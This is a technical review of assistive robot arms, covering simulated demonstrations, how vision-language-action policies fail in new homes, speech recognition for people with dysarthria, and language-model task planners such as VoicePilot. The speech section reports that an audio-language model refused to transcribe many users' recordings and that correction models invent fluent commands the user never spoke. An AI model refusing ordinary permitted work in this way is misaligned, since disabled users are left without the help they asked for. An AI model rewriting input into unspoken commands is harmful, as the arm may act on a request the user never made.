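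The simulated person is the weak point of demonstrations collected in simulation. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) observes that many existing approaches use simulated people who barely move. The paper trains a second policy to move the simulated person, with a reward for movements that resemble motion-capture recordings of people. The simulated person also responds to the robot as it helps. The paper then uses this setup to collect robot demonstrations, trains robot policies on them, and reports a preliminary trial on a real robot. The result depends on whose movements were recorded. A simulated person trained on recordings of healthy people will not reproduce a spasm or the way somebody with muscular dystrophy shifts their weight.

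Virtual reality lets a simulation include a real person's reactions without physical risk. In *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), eight people wore a headset and took the place of the person receiving help from a simulated PR2 or Jaco robot. Each completed 16 trials across four tasks. All eight were able-bodied adults, so the study recorded how people move when they can lean towards a cup or pull back from it.

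### Users as demonstrators

The usual ways of demonstrating a task to a robot arm require working hands. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compares demonstration methods, including pushing the arm through the task by hand and steering it with a virtual-reality controller. Many users of assistive arms can do neither, though it would make sense for them to give the demonstrations because they know better than anyone how a cup should approach their mouth. They would have to use a head-joystick or a single switch, and imitation learning would copy the traits of that interface along with the task.

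Suppose a user controls the arm with one switch while a screen highlights the possible directions in turn. They wait three seconds for the right direction, then move the arm for one second. At 15 recorded steps per second, each cycle gives 45 steps without movement and 15 with movement. The camera image barely changes during the wait, so the policy is trained on nearly identical images paired with two different actions, staying still and moving at speed v.

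What the policy does with this depends on how it produces actions. If it outputs the average, it moves at

¾ · 0 + ¼ · v = v/4,

a quarter of the intended speed. If it outputs the most common action, it stays still, which leaves the picture unchanged, so it may stay still forever. A flow-matching model such as SmolVLA can produce either answer, depending on the starting noise, so it would probably start and stop much as the user did. The end of each wait depended on the highlighted direction on the user's screen, which the policy cannot see.

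Moving along one axis at a time causes a different problem. To reach a cup that is to the left and lower down, a user may move left first on some runs and down first on others. A policy that averages these demonstrations would move diagonally. This is often better in open space, but if the user went left first to clear the edge of a tray, the diagonal path hits the tray.

Engineers could delete the still steps, or keep the positions the user reached and have software fit a smooth path through them. Either could help, but some pauses are part of the task. If the user held the cup ten centimetres from their lips until they had swallowed, deleting that pause trains the arm to keep moving toward their mouth. An interface could mark which pauses were intentional, but this would require one more input from the user. Engineers could also use shared control during the demonstration, as in the EDAN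 recordings, where software coordinates the joints and the user supplies simpler commands. The motion is then smoother, but the software partly determines how the arm pours.

No published study seems to compare policies trained on disabled users' own slow demonstrations with policies trained on an able-bodied operator's. The closest evidence is from *Immersive Demonstrations are the Key to Imitation Learning* (Li, Chappell and Rojas, 2023), in which ten people demonstrated a pick-and-place task with and without a device that let them feel the gripper's force. With the device, they gripped more gently and varied less, and their recorded movements were quicker to carry out. Policies trained on those demonstrations showed the same benefits, even though they received no force data. So the interface used for demonstrations can change how hard a policy grips, and pauses and single-axis movements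 in the demonstrations seem likely to carry over to the policy too.

Users could also contribute without giving separate demonstrations. *SARI* (2022) describes an arm that learns from the steering people already do every day. This would spare them recording sessions, but the arm would still pick up the habits of their interface. Alternatively, a caregiver could move the arm. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol, with no results published yet, for a study in which nurses, therapists and family carers teach two Jaco arms by hand over three visits to a home-like research house. The interface separates planning from movement. The teacher lists the skills a task needs, demonstrates each one, and then combines them into a sequence. In the study, the care provider does all of this, but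 a user who can speak could list and combine the skills and decide which demonstrations to keep, while the caregiver guides the arm.

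## Why policies fail in homes they were not trained in

Demonstrations record specific objects, rooms and camera positions, no matter who gives them. Every new home creates a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it encounters in use. Closing the curtains or buying new mugs causes another shift in a familiar home.

A change from the training conditions makes failure more likely but not certain. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, 1,400 times in simulation, each time with a change to the scene, the camera image, the robot or the instruction. The policy failed in 649 of those runs. The effect of a change depends largely on what has changed.

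### What differs between homes

The most obvious differences are in the objects. The user's cup may have a shape that no demonstration included, or it may stand behind a pill box and a phone charger. Lighting and background also vary. The bedroom may be dim, or the cup may be on a patterned tablecloth in full sun.

The camera and the arm may also be mounted in different places than in training. If a technician clamps the arm to a wheelchair a few centimetres further back than in the recordings, the same joint positions leave the gripper a few centimetres short of the cup. A camera on a different armrest shows the tray from a new angle. Users may also word their requests differently, saying "I'd like my tea" where the training data has "pick up the mug".

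The user adds conditions that general robot datasets rarely include. A ventilator tube may cross the space between the gripper and the mouth, or a blanket may hide the edge of the tray. Tilting the seat back to relieve pressure on the skin can move the mouth relative to the arm, and a spasm can push a hand in front of the cup. Errors in these conditions can be worse than the missed grasp that misjudging a tablecloth might cause, because a policy that misjudges a tube may pull on it.

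### How small errors compound

A short calculation shows where the T² in Ross and colleagues' bound for imitation learning comes from.

Suppose a task takes T steps and every bad step costs 1. In situations like the demonstrated ones, the policy errs with probability ε per step. Nothing is known about its error rate elsewhere, so the worst case is that one error makes all later steps bad too. The chance that the first error comes at step t is at most ε, and it spoils that step and all those after it, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all steps gives

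expected bad steps ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

A 20-second reach for the cup at 15 commands a second has 300 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand steps, the chance of at least one error is 26%. If the policy never recovers after its first error, the expected number of bad steps is about 41, just under the bound of 45. Doubling the reach's duration raises the expected number to about 149, more than three and a half times as many. A policy that always recovered on the next step would average only 0.3 bad steps in the short reach and 0.6 in the long one.

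Real policies fall between these extremes because they recover from some errors and not others. Baik and Lee (2026) describe in *SimVLA* how small prediction errors on a mobile robot lead to a badly placed base, a changed view or a missed grasp. They therefore ran their policy in varied simulated rooms and added 22,000 of its own runs, totaling 460 hours, to the training data.

Action chunks reduce the number of decisions. With 15 movements per chunk, the 20-second reach takes 20 decisions instead of 300, and at one error per thousand decisions the chance of any error drops from 26% to 2%. But a chunk is harder to get right than a single movement, and if its error rate is 15 times higher, the chance is back at 26%. An error inside a chunk also continues until the policy receives its next picture, which makes chunks a poor choice when the cup is close to somebody's face.

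Broad pretraining widens the range of situations in which the policy produces sensible movements, so an arm that has drifted off the demonstrated path is more likely to return to it. The worst-case error bound stays the same, but the error of a policy that usually recovers stays well below it.

### Near-perfect scores in simulation

Many VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks whose test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs, six of which scored above 90%, by changing one aspect of the test at a time. On the unchanged tasks, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) succeeded 94.2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT (an improved OpenVLA) 97.1%. The table gives both models' success rates after each change. It also includes MCF-Proto, a model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) that expresses movements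 relative to the observed scene instead of a fixed frame.

| Change in the test | Possible equivalent at home | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External camera moved | Camera on the other armrest | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% |
| Arm starts in another pose | Arm folded away differently | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% |
| Instruction reworded | User's own phrasing | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
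| Lighting | Lamp on, curtains closed | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Background textures | New tablecloth | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | Smeared lens | 79.4% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Objects added or moved | Clutter on the tray | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% |

Several of these seven changes usually occur together in a home. If their effects on π0 were independent, then new lighting, a new tablecloth and a rearranged tray would together reduce its success rate to about 50%, and moving the camera as well would reduce it to about 8%. None of the seven changes adds a person to the scene, so the scores don't measure the effects of tubes, blankets or a moving head.

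Further tests by Fei and colleagues explain how a model can score well and still be fragile. Adding distracting objects did little harm to several models, but moving the target object sharply reduced their success, which suggests that they had largely memorised where it stood. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup. In LIBERO, a policy can succeed by repeating what it did in that scene during training. In a user's kitchen, the cup stands somewhere new, and often only the words indicate which object the user wants.

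A wrist camera partly protects a policy against changes in the external camera's position. When the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a wrist camera and from 95.3% to 16.8% without one. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view depends less on where the arm is mounted.

The gap is clearly smaller in newer models than in those from 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and in 80.03% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, without extra training for the variants. It still failed on about one variant in five, though each variant made only a single kind of change.

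Simulation itself is not the main reason for the inflated scores. RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, tests generalist policies on 120 tasks, and π0 succeeded in only 5.0% of runs and π0.5 in 28.0%. By late 2026 the leading entry, listed as an "agentic" language model, had reached 86.0%, and the best system listed as a VLA had reached 49.2%. Current methods can therefore do much better than π0.5 on this benchmark, but these results don't show how well they would work in a home.

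### RoboArena: tests on real tables

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on real robots at seven universities, all using the same type of arm as the DROID dataset. The evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions without knowing which was which. They gave each a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which they preferred. The study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons. Evaluators also scored the other five policies on each task, giving 4,284 runs.

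Because the tasks differ so much in difficulty, the ranking method estimates difficulty along with skill. It sorts tasks into hidden groups and models the chance that policy A beats policy B as

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · pₐ,ₜ · (1 − p_b,ₜ),

where νₜ is the share of tasks in group t, and pₐ,ₜ and p_b,ₜ are the chances that A and B solve a task from that group. In other words, A wins when it solves the task and B doesn't. The resulting rankings matched the full set of 4,284 runs better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did.

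A user cannot tell from a ranking how often the arm will succeed. Song and colleagues used RoboArena data collected up to 13 May to calculate success rates of 46.95% for π0.5 over 667 episodes and 35.25% for π0 over 1,125. With samples of this size, chance could shift each rate by about four percentage points either way. The choice of tasks probably matters more, since evaluators can pick harder ones as policies improve. A rate near 50% therefore applies to the tasks that robotics researchers found interesting, and a user who mostly asks for the same cup might see a higher or lower rate.

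The RoboArena leaderboard has also had problems with its data. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (June 2026), Pertsch reported evidence of manipulation and changes to the procedure. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a roboticist's blog post, some teams that volunteered to assess policies often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. RoboArena now marks entries with few evaluations. In the post's comparison of three leaderboards, no policy leads on all of them.

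RoboArena's policies worked well across varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, which seems to contradict LIBERO-Plus. Training data probably explains much of the difference. The RoboArena policies had trained on DROID, which has hundreds of scenes and camera positions, while LIBERO keeps the camera in one place. π0 had broad pretraining in both cases, so a narrow final round of training can apparently undo much of the benefit of that pretraining.

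The evaluators were also able-bodied supervisors of the kind robot learning usually assumes. Before a new policy joined the pool, a specially trained evaluator ran it in a test environment, ready to intervene if it was about to damage the robot. Atreya and colleagues compare this person to a test driver.

### Tests in unfamiliar rooms

The best evidence that a VLA can work in a new home comes from Black and colleagues' tests of π0.5. They varied the number of locations in the mobile-robot training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training samples constant. Average performance on four household tasks generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well in mock homes as a version trained on data from those same homes. Black and colleagues also trained versions without the other robot and web data, and these did significantly worse, even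 when their training data came from the test homes.

Most assistive prototypes have had to learn each skill from about 50 demonstrations in one room. A policy trained in one room can perform much worse elsewhere. Baik and Lee tuned π0.5 on 200 demonstrations per task in a mock kitchen, where it completed 67.8% of the subgoals. It completed 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The comparison is imperfect because the kitchen test covered five tasks, the pantry three and the home two, with only ten trials per task in the home. But moving objects and furniture or changing the lighting and background in the mock kitchen also caused substantial losses, and increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 200 helped little.

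Their own policy, trained only on simulated data, completed an average of 54.4% of subgoals and performed similarly in all three places. Its main training set contained about 200,000 runs in 100 generated houses. This supports the view that the variety of training data matters more than whether it was recorded in the real world. Even so, the robot failed to complete nearly half of the subgoals, and the simulated kitchens had no wheelchair user.

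*HEIR* (2026) found that, without further training, openly available models often failed so badly on real robots in household scenes that comparing them directly was uninformative. After the models were tuned, each attempted 20 pick-and-place tasks three times. The newer models, Lingbot-VLA2 and FastWAM, succeeded in 68.33% and 60.00% of their 60 trials, compared with 36.67% for π0.5, so even the best model failed almost a third of the time.

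Company results from 2026 are more encouraging. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that its model, a successor to π0.5, follows varied instructions in unseen environments, carries out multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances, and can make a robot fold laundry without earlier training on that task. These claims are a reason not to assume that every current model will fail in a new kitchen. However, they come from the developer's own tests, and an assistive arm adds a different mount, different cameras and a person within reach.

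### Wrong objects and missed grasps

A policy can choose the wrong object or do the wrong thing with it. It can also choose correctly but fail during contact, by missing the grasp, knocking the object over or letting go too early. Song and colleagues designed Assistron around contact failures, which they describe as common, but they give examples and no count of failures by type. In one of their own runs, π0.5 failed in the first way when it did not act on a request for a grape.

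In RoboArena's evaluations of seven policies, the policies did best at picking up, placing and pushing objects, and worse when a task required precise alignment, several steps or attention to an object's colour or type. Even the strongest, π0-FAST-DROID, sometimes took the wrong item and sometimes ended a run still holding the object. Policies that generate actions as a sequence of discrete codes followed precise instructions better than flow-matching policies. Wiping and scooping, which an assistive arm needs for washing and feeding, were difficult overall. Attempts often ended in partial movements or a frozen arm, though the flow-matching policies did comparatively well at wiping.

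Black and colleagues recorded how often a robot running π0.5 selected the object named in the command and how often it then put that object in the right place. Both rates improved with more training locations. Leaving out web data made performance on unfamiliar types of object significantly worse, so general knowledge about what things look like helps the robot choose the right object.

When recent, broadly trained models fail on simple requests with an obvious target, the problem is probably most often physical contact, such as a missed grasp. Failures of meaning, such as choosing the wrong object, become more important when several objects could fit the request or when narrow training has tied a movement to a familiar scene. A user can usually see a missed grasp and ask for another attempt, but a successful grasp of the wrong pill bottle is harder to notice, especially if the label faces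 away from the wheelchair.

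## Recognising the speech of people with dysarthria

The policies in those tests received their instructions as written text. When a user speaks to an arm, a speech recogniser has to produce that text first, and every error it makes becomes part of the instruction. Recognisers now get fewer than one word in twenty wrong on typical speech, but more than half wrong on severely dysarthric speech.

### Why users of assistive arms often have dysarthria

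The brain controls the arms and the speech muscles through neighbouring pathways, and ALS, cerebral palsy or a stroke often damages both. *Silent Speech Interfaces for Speech Restoration* (2020) reports dysarthria in about 25% of people after a stroke, 33% after a traumatic brain injury and 60% of those with Parkinson's disease. A spinal cord injury in the neck usually spares the tongue and lips.

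Dysarthria changes several parts of the speech signal at once. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) lists imprecise consonants, distorted vowels, unusual stress and rhythm, too much air through the nose and a variable speaking rate. People with Parkinson's disease often have soft, breathy voices with a flat pitch. Two people with equally severe dysarthria can therefore sound quite different.

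A person's speech also changes over time. Speech muscles tire, so a command that works at breakfast may fail in the evening. In ALS, speech deteriorates over months, and the user's voice gradually stops resembling the recordings used to tune the recogniser. A ventilator adds noise, and because it delivers air in cycles, it can force a person to pause mid-sentence. If the software treats a long pause as the end of a command, "bring the cup to my mouth" may become "bring the cup". *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users* describes an analysis of disabled users' reviews of household voice assistants, in which the main difficulties were having to speak aloud and having to time the command precisely. The error rates below are not broken down by time of day or ventilator use, so the size of these effects cannot be estimated from them.

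### How a recogniser works and where it fails

A recogniser first converts the sound into a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. One neural network, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into features. In a common design, a second network, the decoder, then outputs the text piece by piece. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

log P(w₁ | x) + log P(w₂ | w₁, x) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, x) + …,

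where x is the audio and w₁, w₂ and so on are the pieces of the correct transcript. Each prediction depends on the sound and on the text so far. If a truck passes while somebody says "a cup of tea", the first three words help the decoder supply the fourth.

The sounds of dysarthric speech often match the wrong words, which then make the decoder's predictions of the next words less accurate. *EasyCall corpus* (2021), which presents a dataset of spoken commands, gives the example of a person who cannot pronounce "st" and says "top" instead of "stop". The recogniser may transcribe the sound accurately and still get the command wrong. Repeating the command doesn't help if the person mispronounces it the same way every time.

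Word error rate measures how far a transcript is from what the person said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words spoken. If "bring the cup to my mouth" becomes "bring a cup my mouth", there is one substitution and one deletion in six words, which gives 33%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. One of the two recognisers tested for *EasyCall corpus* averaged 135% on dysarthric speakers, compared with 27% on healthy ones.

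### Error rates by severity

For years, researchers had very little dysarthric speech to work with. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for standardised tests was UASpeech, with 22 hours from 16 speakers, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025). Over that period, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and five for other speech. TORGO, another widely used collection, has eight speakers with cerebral palsy or ALS. Google's Project Euphonia later recorded many more people and trained recognisers for individual speakers.

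The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois, has since collected speech from hundreds of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. Participants record themselves at home on their own devices. For the project's 2025 challenge, 22 teams built recognisers and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The best team reached a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an unmodified version of Whisper. The team fine-tuned an existing NVIDIA model on the project's recordings, cut long recordings into sentences and averaged the model's weights from several points in training.

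That 8.11% is probably too optimistic for users of assistive arms. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the test speech, and the test had too few speakers with cerebral palsy or stroke to give separate results for them. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) also shows that most of the challenge recordings rated for intelligibility received the mildest rating. The results for ALS are more encouraging, since the five best systems averaged 7.36% on those speakers.

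*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems on 11,218 of the project's recordings, which clinicians had rated from 1 (normal range) to 7 for qualities such as breathiness and imprecise consonants. The table groups the recordings by average rating and gives the word error rates of Qwen3-ASR, the most accurate system overall, and a recent version of Whisper. Neither system was tuned on dysarthric speech.

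| Average clinical rating | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% | 80.5% |

Errors roughly triple between ratings 2 and 3. The last row rests on ten recordings and could easily be off by a wide margin.

Alsayegh and Masood found a similar pattern when they tested eight commercial systems on TORGO in September 2025. Word error rates were 1–8% for mild dysarthria, 18–32% for moderate and 52–69% for severe. But severity labels predict an individual's results poorly. Across the systems, one speaker in the severe group averaged 49% and another 78%. The recordings came from head-mounted microphones, so error rates might be higher with a microphone on a wheelchair. The test left out utterances of one or two words, including "stop", the command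 a user may need most urgently.

### From word errors to wrong commands

If a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong and the errors are independent, it will get every word of a six-word command right with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If a user gives 20 such commands a day, the recogniser will get at least one word wrong in about nine of them.

Real errors are not independent. Ignoring inserted words, a 10% word error rate can leave anywhere from 40% to 90% of six-word commands fully correct. The figure is 40% if every error falls in a different command, and 90% if the errors are concentrated so that every word is wrong in one command in ten. Differences between speakers also matter. If half of the users have no errors and the other half have a 20% error rate, then even with independent errors, 63% of all commands are fully correct, but only 26% of the second group's commands are.

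An arm can often act correctly on an imperfect transcript. Losing "the" from "bring the cup" does no harm, but changing "cup" to "cap" may. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues give an example from the challenge in which the speaker said "how do you spell exercise". The transcript "how to spell exercise" has twice the word error rate of "how do you feel exercise" but keeps the meaning.

*Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognition on 2,647 sentences from the Speech Accessibility Project. The word error rate was 13.63%, but only 1,080 sentences (41%) were transcribed without errors. For 82.5% of the sentences with errors, software that classifies what a speaker wants gave the same answer as it did on the correct transcript. Including the error-free sentences, the answers matched in about 90% of all cases.

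Details such as names, places and times were preserved much less often. The score for extracting them from sentences with errors was only 52%, on a measure that combines missed and false items. For a robot arm, the action is often easier to identify than the object, because "bring" may be one of only five actions it can perform. If a user has six similar containers on a shelf, the arm must recognise the object's name exactly. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sentences were not robot commands and the reference answers came from the same software.

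### Fine-tuning the recogniser

To adapt a recogniser to one speaker, an engineer asks the user to read a list of phrases, ideally including the names of their own objects. The engineer pairs each recording with its text and continues training the model on these pairs, often with most of its weights frozen. Some phrases are kept out of training to check whether the new version is better. A user with ALS has to repeat the exercise as their speech changes, and reading aloud is tiring. Recordings from several times of day would cover more of the variation in the user's voice than one long morning session.

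Tuning a model on the speech of other people with dysarthria already helps considerably. Moure and colleagues tuned Voxtral-Small, which accepts both sound and text, and tested it only on speakers it had not been trained on. Its overall word error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%.

| Diagnosis | Speakers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 70 | 18.3% | 5.9% |
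| Down syndrome | 21 | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 34.7% | 18.0% |

If word errors were independent, tuning would raise the chance of a fully correct six-word command from 30% to 69% for speakers with ALS, and from 8% to 30% for speakers with cerebral palsy. For the most severely impaired speech, the error rate was still 61.6% after tuning, though the test had only 21 such recordings.

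Data from the user's own voice should help most where people with the same diagnosis differ most, as they seem to in cerebral palsy. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached about 5% by receiving a few examples of the speaker's voice with each new recording. This needs no retraining, so users could replace old examples as their voices change. The 5% figure comes from the challenge's Parkinson's-heavy test data, so it isn't directly comparable with the results in the table.

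### Small fixed vocabularies

A recogniser with a short list of commands solves an easier problem. In principle it chooses the word w with the highest value of

P(x | w) · P(w),

where P(x | w) says how well the sound x fits the word and P(w) how likely the word is beforehand. Suppose a slurred sound fits "top" three times as well as "stop". If both words are equally likely, an open-vocabulary recogniser chooses "top". If "top" is not on the list, its P(w) is zero, and "stop" wins unless another listed word fits better. Engineers can also choose words that this particular user pronounces distinctly, or use a hum or another sound that isn't a word at all.

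Speech recognisers with small vocabularies worked for some people with severe dysarthria long before modern recognisers. *Estimation of Phoneme-Specific HMM Topologies for the Automatic Recognition of Dysarthric Speech* cites a British system that recognised over 80% of commands from such speakers with a vocabulary of 7 to 10 words. That accuracy is useful for a light switch but poor for steering an arm, because at 80% a sequence of ten commands is recognised without error only 11% of the time. A small vocabulary is therefore better suited to commands that start a whole task, such as "drink", than to commands that move the gripper left or down.

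The recogniser must also reject sounds that don't closely match any command on the list, or a cough could start a task. A stricter threshold rejects more coughs but also more genuine commands. A short list limits what the user can ask for. CapisciAMe, a recogniser trained for commands from people with dysarthria, understands the ten digits and a few dozen other words. Disabled participants in *Co-designing the integration of voice-based conversational AI and web augmentation* expected that limit to remain a problem for browsing the web. It would be at least as restrictive for an arm that can handle any object in a kitchen.

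### Models that take audio directly

An audio-language model takes the sound itself as input, as VoiceGuard's router does, and can combine it with written instructions. In theory, an engineer could write in those instructions that the speaker has cerebral palsy and slurs consonants, and the model would adjust.

Moure and colleagues tested ten models and found that providing the speaker's diagnosis or a detailed clinical profile gave negligible improvements and often made transcripts worse. On the two models they examined more closely, somebody else's profile was not consistently better or worse than the speaker's own. Without a profile, the audio-language models were about as accurate as ordinary recognisers. The best audio-language model had a word error rate of 13.8%, compared with 13.4% for the recogniser Qwen3-ASR.

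Models that can converse also fail in new ways. When Moure and colleagues gave Gemma-4-12B a clinical prompt, it output a refusal for about 24% of recordings and for 52% of short commands addressed to a digital assistant. It treated these recordings as requests to itself and replied that it could not fulfil them. An arm that depended on such a model might do nothing when its user asked for a drink. On severely dysarthric speech from TORGO, GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages. Alsayegh and Masood reduced its word error rate from 60.1% to 52.9% by instructing it to transcribe the English word for word, but this only brought it level with Whisper.

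### Correction by a language model

A language model can also correct the recogniser's transcript. Zheng and colleagues had a recogniser output its five best guesses for each sentence. A language model then kept the words the guesses agreed on and rewrote or combined the uncertain parts. Without tuning, this made almost no difference. After tuning on about 31,000 sentences from people with dysarthria, the best model lowered the word error rate from 13.63% to 11.78% and rarely introduced errors into a correct transcript.

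A model tuned to correct transcripts of typical speech did worse, raising the overall word error rate to 16.96% and introducing errors into transcripts that had been perfect. Over a third of those sentences, however, were affected by harmless mismatches such as "I'm" and "I am". The model also slightly improved the software's ability to identify what speakers wanted, so a higher word error rate did not always mean a less useful transcript.

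The serious danger is a fluent command that the user never spoke. Suppose someone says "move the cup back", and the recogniser outputs "move cup black". A language model may turn that into "move the black cup". Software could notice that the garbled version looks wrong and ask the user, but the corrected version looks fine, and if there is a black cup on the tray, the arm will reach for it. Giving the language model a list of visible objects would prevent requests for things that aren't there, but it would also make such mistakes more plausible. Moure and colleagues warn about this "hallucinated correction", particularly in communication aids. A safer design keeps the recogniser's original guesses, so that a later step can check whether they support the corrected command.

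### People with dysarthria commanding robots

Few studies seem to have had people with dysarthria command a robot. In *Cybernic robot hand-arm that realizes cooperative work as a new hand-arm*, three men, each with one impaired arm, used a robotic hand and arm. One of them, aged 56, had slightly slurred speech after a brain haemorrhage and could carry out every operation by voice. Slight slurring therefore need not rule out voice control, but this is one man with a mild impairment who could still use his other arm. *Speech-Based Human and Service Robot Interaction* (Caballero Morales, Bonilla Enríquez and Trujillo Romero, 2013) describes work on speech control of a service robot for Mexican speakers with dysarthria, many of whom also have difficulty with switches and keyboards.

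Two other studies of voice-controlled robots did not examine dysarthria. *Efficient Self-Attention Model for Speech Recognition-Based Assistive Robots Control* tested spoken commands for a Jaco arm with four able-bodied people aged 22 to 35. *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2024) tested a feeding robot with 11 older adults at an independent living facility, which is closer to the intended use.

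*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* reports a 12-day home study in which a man with quadriplegia moved the robot with signals from his forearm muscles. He switched between control modes with spoken keywords, which Whisper transcribed, and could also name an object for the robot to line up with. This division of work is sensible, because earlier research cited by Hansen, Tully and colleagues (2024) in *A Multimodal Assistive-Robotic-Arm Control System to Increase Independence After Tetraplegia* found voice too exhausting for continuous movement but usable for single commands. However, the man's injury was at C5, which normally leaves articulation intact, so the study provides little evidence of how well Whisper would transcribe slurred commands in a home.

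### Users who cannot speak

People who cannot speak intelligibly often use a speech-generating device, which speaks text that they type or select. Someone without hand function may type by gaze, looking at each letter on a screen until the device accepts it. "Bring the cup to my mouth" has 25 characters with spaces, so at one second per character it takes 25 seconds. That is about 14 words a minute, or about 7 at two seconds per character. Gaze typing speeds are generally between 5 and 20 words a minute, compared with about 150 for conversation.

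Typing with a single switch is slower still. In row-and-column scanning, the screen highlights each row of letters in turn until the user presses the switch, then each letter in that row until the user presses it again. With six rows of five letters, one second per step and all positions equally likely, a letter takes 6.5 seconds on average. The same command takes 2 minutes and 43 seconds, or about 2 words a minute. Word prediction and placing common letters first can shorten the time considerably.

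Users can store commands in a communication aid and choose one with a single selection. This is fast for daily routines but doesn't help when an object is somewhere unusual. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, describes apps that learn a person's words or sounds and produce clear speech from them, and reports some evidence that these may be faster than conventional aids. A communication aid can also send text straight to the arm's software. This avoids speech recognition errors, so someone who can't speak may be able to give commands more reliably, even by typing slowly, than someone who speaks quickly with severe dysarthria.

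Some alternatives avoid language. Eight non-verbal participants in *AnyUser* (2026) instructed a robot by sketching on a picture of the room shown on a tablet, which requires some use of the hands. In the study by Hansen and colleagues, two people with tetraplegia selected an object in virtual reality by looking at it and confirmed the choice by tensing a neck muscle in a grimace. Both preferred such muscle signals to winking. Looking and grimacing is much faster than typing "pick up the cup", but it identifies only the object, so the user still needs a way to specify the action.

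## Turning a spoken request into arm actions

The user can speak, type or select a stored phrase to give the arm's software a request such as "bring the cup to my mouth". The request doesn't specify where the cup is, how to hold it or when to stop. A task planner, often a large language model, turns the request into a sequence of skills that the arm can carry out.

To bring the cup to the user's mouth, the planner might output a structured call such as `deliver(target=cup, destination=mouth)` or an equivalent short program. Ordinary software then checks that the arm has that skill, that a cup is in view and that the speed is within limits. If the output passes, the software starts the skill, a scripted routine or learned policy that produces the joint movements.

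A language model can output almost anything, but software can check its output against a list of permitted skills and speeds that engineers can read and test entry by entry. Designs differ mainly in how much the model's output determines before this check, and some have no check.

### Programs written by a language model

*VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is the fuller account of the feeding study with 11 older adults. The researchers connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to Obi, a commercial feeding robot with a spoon and four bowls. Obi's users normally press one button to choose a bowl and another to scoop. The researchers wrote Python functions for scooping from a bowl, scraping its sides and moving the spoon to the mouth, and described them in the prompt. They also listed the food in each bowl, because Obi has no built-in perception. The user says "Hey Obi" followed by a request,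 Whisper transcribes it, and GPT-3.5 writes a program that calls the functions.

Each function moves the arm along a fixed path, so the model cannot create a new route past someone's face, but it can still write a faulty program. In early tests it imported modules that did not exist and defined unnecessary functions, so the researchers added stricter rules to the prompt. When the model could choose any speed up to 80 degrees per second, the robot sped up and slowed down unpredictably, so the researchers replaced that range with a scale from 0 to 5 and had separate software check the values.

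A program can pass a check on every call's values and still run the calls in an unsafe order. The nine basic calls (four for scooping from bowls, four for scraping them and one for moving to the mouth) allow 9⁵ = 59,049 programs of five calls, even at a single speed. Most would be harmless, but some would deliver several spoonfuls with no time to swallow. Padmanabha and colleagues instructed the language model in its prompt to pause for four seconds between bites by default. A minimum pause written into the feeding function would apply every time, even if the model overlooked that instruction.

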